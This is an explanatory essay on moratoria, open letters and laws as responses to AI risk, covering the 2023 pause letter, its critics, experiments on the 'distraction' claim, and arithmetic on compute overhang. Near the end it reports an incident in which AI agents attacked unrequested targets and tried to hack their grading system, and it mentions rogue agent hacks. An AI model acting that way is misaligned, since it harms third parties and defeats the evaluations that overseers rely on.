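# Moratoria, open letters and new laws as responses to AI risk: the arguments and the track record

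## What moratoria, open letters and laws are meant to do

People who fear harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to slow it down or make it safer mainly through moratoria, open letters and laws. They fear misuse (such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon), loss of control over AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, and social disruption such as mass unemployment. Scientists, campaigners and governments have used the same instruments to deal with genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, and people draw opposite conclusions from that track record. They disagree partly about the facts, but much of the disagreement comes from expecting different things of the instruments or looking at different cases.

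### Who acts, and whom it binds

A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or imposed stop to a named activity, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Hank Greely, director of Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, contrasted agreed and imposed pauses in *On Asilomars* (2015), an essay named after the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Researchers themselves called for the halt to recombinant DNA work, whereas in October 2014 the US government suspended funding for gain-of-function research on viruses, which includes experiments that can make a virus more dangerous. Researchers who break a pause agreed among colleagues lose standing with them and possibly nothing else, while those who defy a funding moratorium lose their grants, though anyone with private money can carry on.

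An open letter is a public statement in which named signatories ask others to act. It binds nobody, including the signatories, and a company that ignores it risks some bad press. People easily confuse a letter with the action its signatories want. The best-known AI letter, published in 2023, called for a six-month pause, but no pause followed.

A law binds everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can punish those who break it. Legislators can impose a moratorium or merely require companies to publish their safety plans. Laws on AI often apply only to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually set the threshold by training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. To regulate AI beyond their borders, governments need a treaty and verification, some means of checking that the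 other parties comply.

### The case for them

The most direct argument for these measures is that they buy time for safety work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to pace its progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to get enough time, and that it should end only when there is justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. Narrow AI systems for biology and medicine would continue during the moratorium. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need not stop development now but should keep the ability to stop it later, for example by gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. All three proposals assume that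 the measure would slow the dangerous work, and the first two also assume that somebody would use the delay well.

The other argument is that these measures can change norms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so pushing dangerous research outside accepted norms would probably deter many of them. An open letter can make a worry respectable, and a mild law can prepare the way for a strict one. Amodei favours first making companies disclose what they do, then using the evidence to write binding rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this sequence is slow. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025, while Amodei expects "powerful AI" within a year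 or two. Even a failed proposal may shift norms, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, scholars revive the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a failed American plan from the 1940s. This is some evidence that radical proposals stay in circulation, but not that governments will adopt them.

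### The case against them

Some critics call these measures symbolic. Signing a letter is much easier than stopping development, so a company can praise restraint and keep training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Laws can be symbolic too. *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004), a review of research on campaign groups, points out that officials can implement a hard-won policy in a way that makes it merely symbolic. Amodei similarly worries that overly prescriptive AI laws could become "safety theater".

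Other critics think the measures backfire. Restricted activity can move to a place or an actor outside the restriction, which is called displacement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a government that restrains only its own industry exposes itself to foreign progress, and that a mutual agreement holds only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. A pause can also create a compute overhang, in which computing power piles up unused and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Another concern is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the researcher Joanna Bryson called a 2023 statement on AI risk "openly regulatory interference", and AI ethicists told *Nature* that they feared talk of doom was helping technology firms and weakening regulation. Finally, restraint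 can forgo benefits. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) gives the example of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

The objections that AI measures are empty and that they are ruinous are hard to apply to the same measure, because a pause that nobody observes displaces nothing and causes no deaths. Someone who makes both objections presumably has different measures in mind for each, and should say which.

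### Five levels of effect

Much of the quarrel over whether a measure "worked" goes away once one asks how far it got. A measure can reach five results, in this order:

1. Attention: journalists, officials and the public discuss the danger.
2. A pledge: a company or a government promises to do something about it.
3. A binding rule: a legislature, a regulator or a group of states turns the promise into an obligation.
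4. Compliance: the people under the obligation actually change what they do.
5. A change in the risk itself: the harm becomes less likely or less severe.

Andrews and Edwards use a similar scheme for campaign groups. Its stages are setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, achieving favourable policies, influencing their implementation, and making lasting changes to the priorities and resources of political institutions. For AI, it makes sense for the last stage to be the effect on the risk, since an institution can change its priorities and resources in response to a danger without reducing it. Andrews and Edwards separate the stages because different factors decide the outcome at each, and that reason also applies to AI.

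A famous letter can attract wide attention without changing the risk at all. Attention depends on who signs and on what editors find interesting. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed the 2023 letter, calls the public reaction "explosive" and reports that nearly every argument for and against the letter appeared within weeks. Changing the risk depends on what a few companies do with their data centres, possibly for years, and a letter doesn't oblige them to do anything. Executives, legislators and enforcement officials can each let the matter drop along the way. If, for illustration, a measure had an even chance of getting through each of the four steps between winning attention and changing the risk, one in sixteen of those that won attention would change the risk. Even a rule that every company obeys may not help if it covers the wrong models.

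Research on older campaigns suggests that the drop is real. In the studies that Andrews and Edwards review, protest against the Vietnam War slightly increased the number of pro-peace votes in the US Senate between 1964 and 1973. Disruptive protest made pro-peace votes more likely but reduced congressional activity on the war, and women's collective action had almost no detectable influence on hearings or votes. Andrews and Edwards conclude that campaign groups play a modest role at best in how Congress votes, but they caution that counting votes may miss what the groups had already done to get an issue considered.

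### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. The summer of 2026 shows how easily a sequence of events can be mistaken for an effect. On 29 July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading companies were asking Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown. On 18 August, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covered a two-week pause in training at OpenAI. By 2 September, Anthropic had paused some training as well.

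The pauses came after the petition, but that order doesn't show that the petition caused them. Kahn links OpenAI's pause to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's to hacks by AI agents. Those incidents could well have led to the pauses without a petition. The petition and the pauses may even share a cause, since Axios traced the petition's momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in capabilities. Pressure from staff may still have made it easier for executives to pause.

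There are better ways to test whether a measure caused a change than noting which came first. Researchers can check whether the change had already begun before the measure, and whether people the measure never affected changed in the same way. A study of equal employment law that Andrews and Edwards discuss used the first check. It found that white Americans' attitudes were already becoming more favourable to racial equality before the civil rights movement, so the movement could not have caused that trend. The movement's effect was narrower than the usual account suggests: it made the issue urgent, which helped to produce the laws.

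### Why famous cases mislead

Comparing cases can mislead when scholars choose them by their outcome, as the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Researchers who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that such control helps growth. Geddes scored countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under government control) and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). Across the developing world, the figure fell to 0.07, and the slope was slightly negative. Many stagnant countries repressed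 their unions just as hard, but the earlier studies had left them out by selecting countries that grew quickly.

Judging moratoria only by the celebrated ones would be the same mistake. Those tend to feature eminent scientists and a dramatic meeting, which may help moratoria work, but testing that would require looking at the forgotten attempts that had them too. Greely thought in 2015 that a couple of examples were too few for any conclusion about the Asilomar process.

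Restraint can also look harder than it is because its failures are more famous than its successes. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember alarming new weapons and the failures of arms control, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. He has been collecting such cases, and in a forum comment he counted about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper investigation. They include Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust", and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Some governments held back because they worried about danger or about their treaty commitments, while others were stopped by infighting or a lack of money. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly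 believed that Parliament had banned them.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from the actors' interests. Some of his explanations are open to challenge. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring, but battery limits seem at least as good a reason.

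AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would have harmed others. That excludes technologies dropped merely because they cost too much. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick promising ones to study in depth. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations and a larger number of plausible cases that the researchers had not yet examined.

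| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, past accidents |
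| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for covid-19 | Review boards get blame for harm and little credit for benefit |

The sums are rough estimates of the value to society. Korzekwa, who summarised the three studies, thinks the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have gained that value. A drug company might have gained little from a vaccine that arrived a month early, in which case it had little temptation to resist.

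With that reservation, he finds that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when they support enforceable rules. Scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. Limits on use also slow later development, because builders learn to make a technology cheaper and safer by producing more of it.

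It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI, as both Maas and Korzekwa admit. Maas notes that states found it easier to abandon projects that would take a long time to reach an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI companies have products to sell at every stage. Korzekwa adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. He also points out that if a single AI system can endanger the whole world, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

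Both collections also have the selection problem Geddes described, because they include only cases in which somebody held back. One good case is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, and the collections are a useful source of ideas about how restraint comes about. They cannot show how often calls for restraint succeed, because they leave out the calls that everyone ignored.

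Records of AI projects have a related gap. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) looked for abandoned AI systems by searching a public repository of AI incidents for responses such as "suspension", "pause" or "withdrawal". Most of the systems it found had already been deployed, so the study also surveyed practitioners to find projects that developers had dropped earlier and quietly. Across technologies in general, Maas's list comes closest to a full count for nuclear weapons programmes, including those where restraint failed. Even there, the proportion of programmes that states abandoned depends on whether a government that only considered a bomb counts as having had a programme.

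## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) demanded the six-month pause. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The letter did not bring about a pause, and people still dispute what else it achieved and whether some of that was harmful.

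### What the institute asked for

The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also asked governments for measures that did not depend on a pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

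The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute as a proxy and pausing runs above some limit, but gave no number. OpenAI had disclosed unusually little about how it built GPT-4, so outsiders could only have guessed at the number.

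The length of the pause is also unclear. The institute conceded in the FAQs that its wider reforms would take more than six months. The letter also sets an open-ended condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Read strictly, this is a second, much more demanding proposal. A laboratory that stopped for six months and then resumed without that confidence would have met the headline demand but not the condition.

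### Who signed and who refused

The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Institute staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute's count was 31,810 signatories in August 2026. *Why They're Worried* gives over 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's count.

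Some of the letter's first signatures were fake, because someone leaked it before the institute was ready and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping as examples. The same article reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, which made the letter look less independent.

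The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite halt and thought the letter understated the danger.

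### No laboratory paused

Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* found advanced AI work "still charging ahead". On the first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 until August 2025, but the gap is poor evidence that the letter slowed the company down. In April 2023, Altman corrected a claim in an earlier version of the letter by saying that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

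Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in the year he signed, and many people took this as proof that he never meant it. He may not have, but it is consistent to want everyone to stop and still compete if nobody does. However, every laboratory can use the same defence. The institute guessed in the FAQs that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and argued that a commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. A letter does not assure a company that its rivals will stop.

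The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argued in June 2026 that the fallback of a government moratorium would have failed too. It said that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to take part, that states would have to open their most sensitive facilities to inspection, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a large country that refused. This objection is strong against a worldwide moratorium but weaker against the institute's first request, which concerned a few companies. The separate worry about compute overhang applies only if a pause happens.

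### The statement that asked for no action

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. An organiser's post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The organisers avoided the earlier embarrassment over false names by confirming each signature by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

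The laboratory heads probably signed in large part because the sentence committed them to nothing, though the two texts also came from different organisations, and in the time between them Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to warn about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and letting experts see how many of their colleagues shared the concern. For that purpose, the names mattered more than a demand. The signatures also put an admission on record, which Aguirre used in complaining that the companies had pressed on "despite admitting the danger".

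Governments had already raised the subject before the statement, however. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a critical reply dated the same day, noted that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

No pause followed the letter, but most of the signatories who have explained why they signed had not expected one. For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed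 even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory really expected the companies to stop.

The signatories wanted attention, but from different people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought that they, unlike a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Others wanted the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped to give cautious companies "some cover", a respectable reason to go slower. He believed they had slowed a little, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

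This was a course paper without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part. Most of the dated interviews are from late April and early May, when it was already obvious that no company would stop, so some signatories may have remembered their expectations as lower than they were. Even so, the paper gives good reason not to treat a signature as agreement with the whole letter, which one respondent had not read in full.

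### What followed and what the letter caused

To mark the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre compiled an impressive list of developments from the previous twelve months. President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. The UK held the first global AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on safe development. The European Parliament passed the AI Act. Company leaders acknowledged the risks in US Senate hearings. Aguirre is careful not to claim that the letter caused any of this.

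Most of the credit for the AI Act must lie elsewhere. The institute's FAQs, written nine days after the letter's date, already listed the Act among the measures it had supported, so the legislation was under way before anyone signed. UNESCO is the best documented case of an official body using the letter. The institute says UNESCO cited it when urging member states to move faster on AI ethics principles, but those principles already existed, and the institute is an interested party.

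The evidence linking the letter to the UK summit is mostly circumstantial. Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed the letter, later chaired the British government's taskforce on advanced AI models, but he presumably signed because he was already worried. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, described the summit as a step towards an "institutional framework" for AI safety, and he does not mention the letter in the remarks Axios quotes. Aguirre also offers no evidence that senators held their hearings because of the letter.

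The letter's effect on public opinion is even harder to establish. Axios reported that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and that voters had begun telling pollsters about theirs, but it gave no figures from before March 2023. Even a sharp rise in concern between two polls would be hard to attribute to the letter, because ChatGPT was spreading throughout those months, and GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came that same spring.

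On this evidence the letter clearly won attention, the first of the five levels, and it may have hastened some pledges and rules that were coming anyway. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Perhaps they had, but developers were still willing to address the subject publicly. Three of the most important signed the extinction statement two months later.

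The institute changed its approach. By September 2023 Aguirre was calling the UK process the best hope of slowing AI, and he dismissed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task". By March 2024 he had concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" by lawmakers. He thought regulation had advanced more slowly than the technology. The institute's 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In 2026, employees of the laboratories wrote their own letter calling for a slowdown.

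### The complaint about hype and distraction

The letter's first note cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, sharply criticized the letter in a statement published on 31 March by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to trust them, and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They also wrote that the letter ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' output.

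AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises the power of the thing it criticises. They matched each of the institute's fears with a more mundane problem that already existed. They worried about people trusting wrong answers rather than about floods of machine-made propaganda, and pointed out that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. The institute feared the end of all jobs, while they described artists whose work companies had used without payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They feared that hackers would extract personal data through AI assistants, not that humanity would lose control of civilisation. A pause on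 new models would not help with any of these problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that containment was a poor fit for a technology so cheap and widely understood. Their example was a compressed language model that ran on a 2020 laptop. But that model was in the same class as GPT-3, and the institute had asked for a halt only above GPT-4. The example shows that nobody could recall the older models, but the institute had not proposed a recall. Their argument for applying product safety and consumer protection law to the applications people use was stronger.

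The critics overstated the letter's neglect of present harms. DAIR wrote that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms", yet praised its call for watermarks on synthetic media, which responds to one of them. The Future of Life Institute replied in the FAQs that the two sets of concerns were compatible and that it had supported measures against both. Many signatories would have agreed with DAIR's priorities. Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that "now we must deal with the clear and present danger", and others talked mainly about misinformation, jobs and corporate power. But they said this in interviews that hardly anyone read, whereas the letter reached the public.

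Critics also objected to who would make the decisions. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) place the letter in a tradition that began with the conferences on recombinant DNA, in which technical experts define a problem, propose the rules and leave the public to accept them. The letter's text partly supports this criticism. It states that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, but it assigns the writing of safety protocols to AI laboratories and independent experts. It also calls for public regulators, but does not explain how ordinary people would take part.

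### Testing the distraction claim

"Distraction" can mean that individuals who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, or that institutions give those harms less money and time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds that its defenders usually skip some. They need to show that talk of extinction caused the investment and hype, when ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They then need to show that the hype drew effort away from current problems. According to the paper, talk of extinction could still distract if it is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harms.

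Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. One group read five news items about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

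| Study | Date (2024) | Participants | Effect of the existential items on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 on a 10-point scale (adjusted P = 0.051); no reliable change in likelihood |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | No reliable change in capability, likelihood or impact |

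As expected, the existential items raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

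One result does suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third study, their ratings were 0.11 points higher. The reported P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, so any drop is likely to be small. The third study is the better guide, although its participants rated all of the harms, while those in the second rated one chosen at random.

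These experiments are limited as evidence about the letter. Participants read a few short items and answered at once, so the results do not show the effect of months of coverage. The fieldwork also began almost a year after the letter, when even the control group had already seen plenty of alarming news. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulation.

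The evidence about institutions is mixed. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside the dangers of the most capable models. The Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at the UK summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers said this was deliberate because other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but if they don't, the result is much what the critics predicted.

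Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection to warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. They belong to organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have a professional interest in the result, but it is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's findings on which harms people already worry about most.

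## Whether a pause buys time

No laboratory paused in 2023, so the letter provided no evidence of whether a pause would have helped, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether one would. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on catastrophic risks post, held a debate on pausing. According to the announcement, *Debate series*, David Manheim would explain how a pause could work, Nora Belrose would set out its risks and Thomas Larsen would propose a policy.

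### What the extra time is for

Most supporters of a pause want time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. How much progress researchers would make in that time depends on the models they can study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares work on their alignment to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, and he thinks another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants time for the public to debate how to use the technology.

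Belrose (2023) had already made a stronger version of the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that researchers improve a system by watching it misbehave, choosing a correction and checking the result, and that a pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which they could "already align pretty well". As evidence, she cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly wrote theory. She thought very little of that theory helped and some of it misled people, and she noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading centre for such work, had admitted that its efforts failed.

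A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* replied that the theorists' failure does not show that the experimenters are succeeding. The commenter argued that the problem may be very hard, and that a model that behaves politely may only be playing a nicer character. Amodei describes a later incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody could have studied that in GPT-4, so Belrose was right that researchers need capable models. But the incident is also evidence against her claim that alignment was not lagging behind capabilities.

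The need for capable models is an argument about when to pause. It was a good reason to continue past GPT-4, but it becomes a poor one once researchers have powerful models that they do not yet understand. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, likewise thinks that time is most valuable shortly before models become very dangerous. But it is hard to know when that is. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, points out that people who prefer smooth progress to a pause tend to assume they know at what level of capability the danger starts. Amodei also has an interest in the answer he gives, since his company would have had to stop in 2023 and the pacing he now proposes does not involve halting training.

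Manheim wanted to use the time for policy work that doesn't require advanced models. He argued that governments should monitor computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and build an international regime that allows only systems shown to be safe. In the comments he accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, a temporary pause in some countries with nothing to follow it. She replied that he might get exactly that if countries never reached an international agreement.

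### How much delay a cap on compute buys

Belrose's other main objection is that a pause would create a compute overhang. A simple calculation with assumed growth rates illustrates how much of the delay this could undo.

Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much developers get out of each unit of compute. The logarithm of compute grows at a rate *c* and the logarithm of efficiency at a rate *a*, so the overall rate of progress is *c* + *a*. Governments then cap training compute for a time *T*, while efficiency keeps improving.

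1. During the cap, developers miss growth of *c* × *T*.
2. Afterwards they progress at the old combined rate, *c* + *a*, so they need *T* × *c*/(*c* + *a*) to make up what they missed. That is the delay.
3. If they immediately recover a share *r* of the missed compute growth when the cap ends, the lasting delay is only (1 − *r*) × *T* × *c*/(*c* + *a*).

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, their product grows 15-fold in a year without a cap and 3-fold with one. After a year under the cap, developers are behind by a factor of five, which takes about 7.1 months to make up at the old pace. A 12-month cap therefore delays them by about 7.1 months if *r* is 0, and causes no lasting delay if *r* is 1.

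Efficiency is hard to measure, and Stein-Perlman noted in 2023 that most research on its growth was not about language models. That growth may also be speeding up. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year, the same cap would cause a delay of about 5.7 months at *r* = 0. But a cap could also slow efficiency gains, since developers discover some improvements only by training at larger scale. If it halved the (logarithmic) rate for the year, the delay would rise from 7.1 to about 9.6 months. All of these changes affect the delay less than *r*, which can eliminate it entirely.

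### What determines the rebound

Belrose expects a large rebound because most proposals for a pause would not restrict hardware research. She points out that the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause. But in one year it would rise only about 1.3-fold, a small part of the assumed 5-fold growth in compute. The rest would have to come from more chips, so the rebound after a short cap depends mainly on how many chips factories make during it and how many of those developers can get.

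| Compute available when a 12-month cap ends | *r* | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 0 | 7.1 months |
| 1.3 times as much (same spending, better chips) | 0.17 | 5.9 months |
| 2.6 times as much (double the spending, better chips) | 0.60 | 2.8 months |
| 5 times as much (all the missed growth) | 1 | None |

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* predicts a low *r* because a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and staff all at once. Manufacturers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field, so developers would have several bottlenecks to clear after the pause, some of them only one after another. Commenters replied that demand would hardly fall, because people also buy these chips for video games and for running existing models. One of them calculated that a three-year pause would end with training runs effectively 32,000 times larger. But this calculation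 assumes three generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last. At the rate Belrose cites, chips would improve about 2.3-fold in that time.

Limits on chip production can raise or lower *r*. While demand for chips exceeds supply, other customers will buy the chips that developers do not buy for training, so production continues and the stock grows. This raises *r* if developers can get those chips later. A longer or broader pause could persuade manufacturers not to build new factories, which would lower *r* because developers cannot quickly replace the missing capacity. A narrow one-year cap on training therefore risks a larger rebound, relative to what it holds back, than a long pause that also covers chips.

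Even with plenty of chips, developers probably would not catch up completely. Stein-Perlman points out that a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done a smaller one. A paused company would also lack the revenue, talent and investment that progress brings in.

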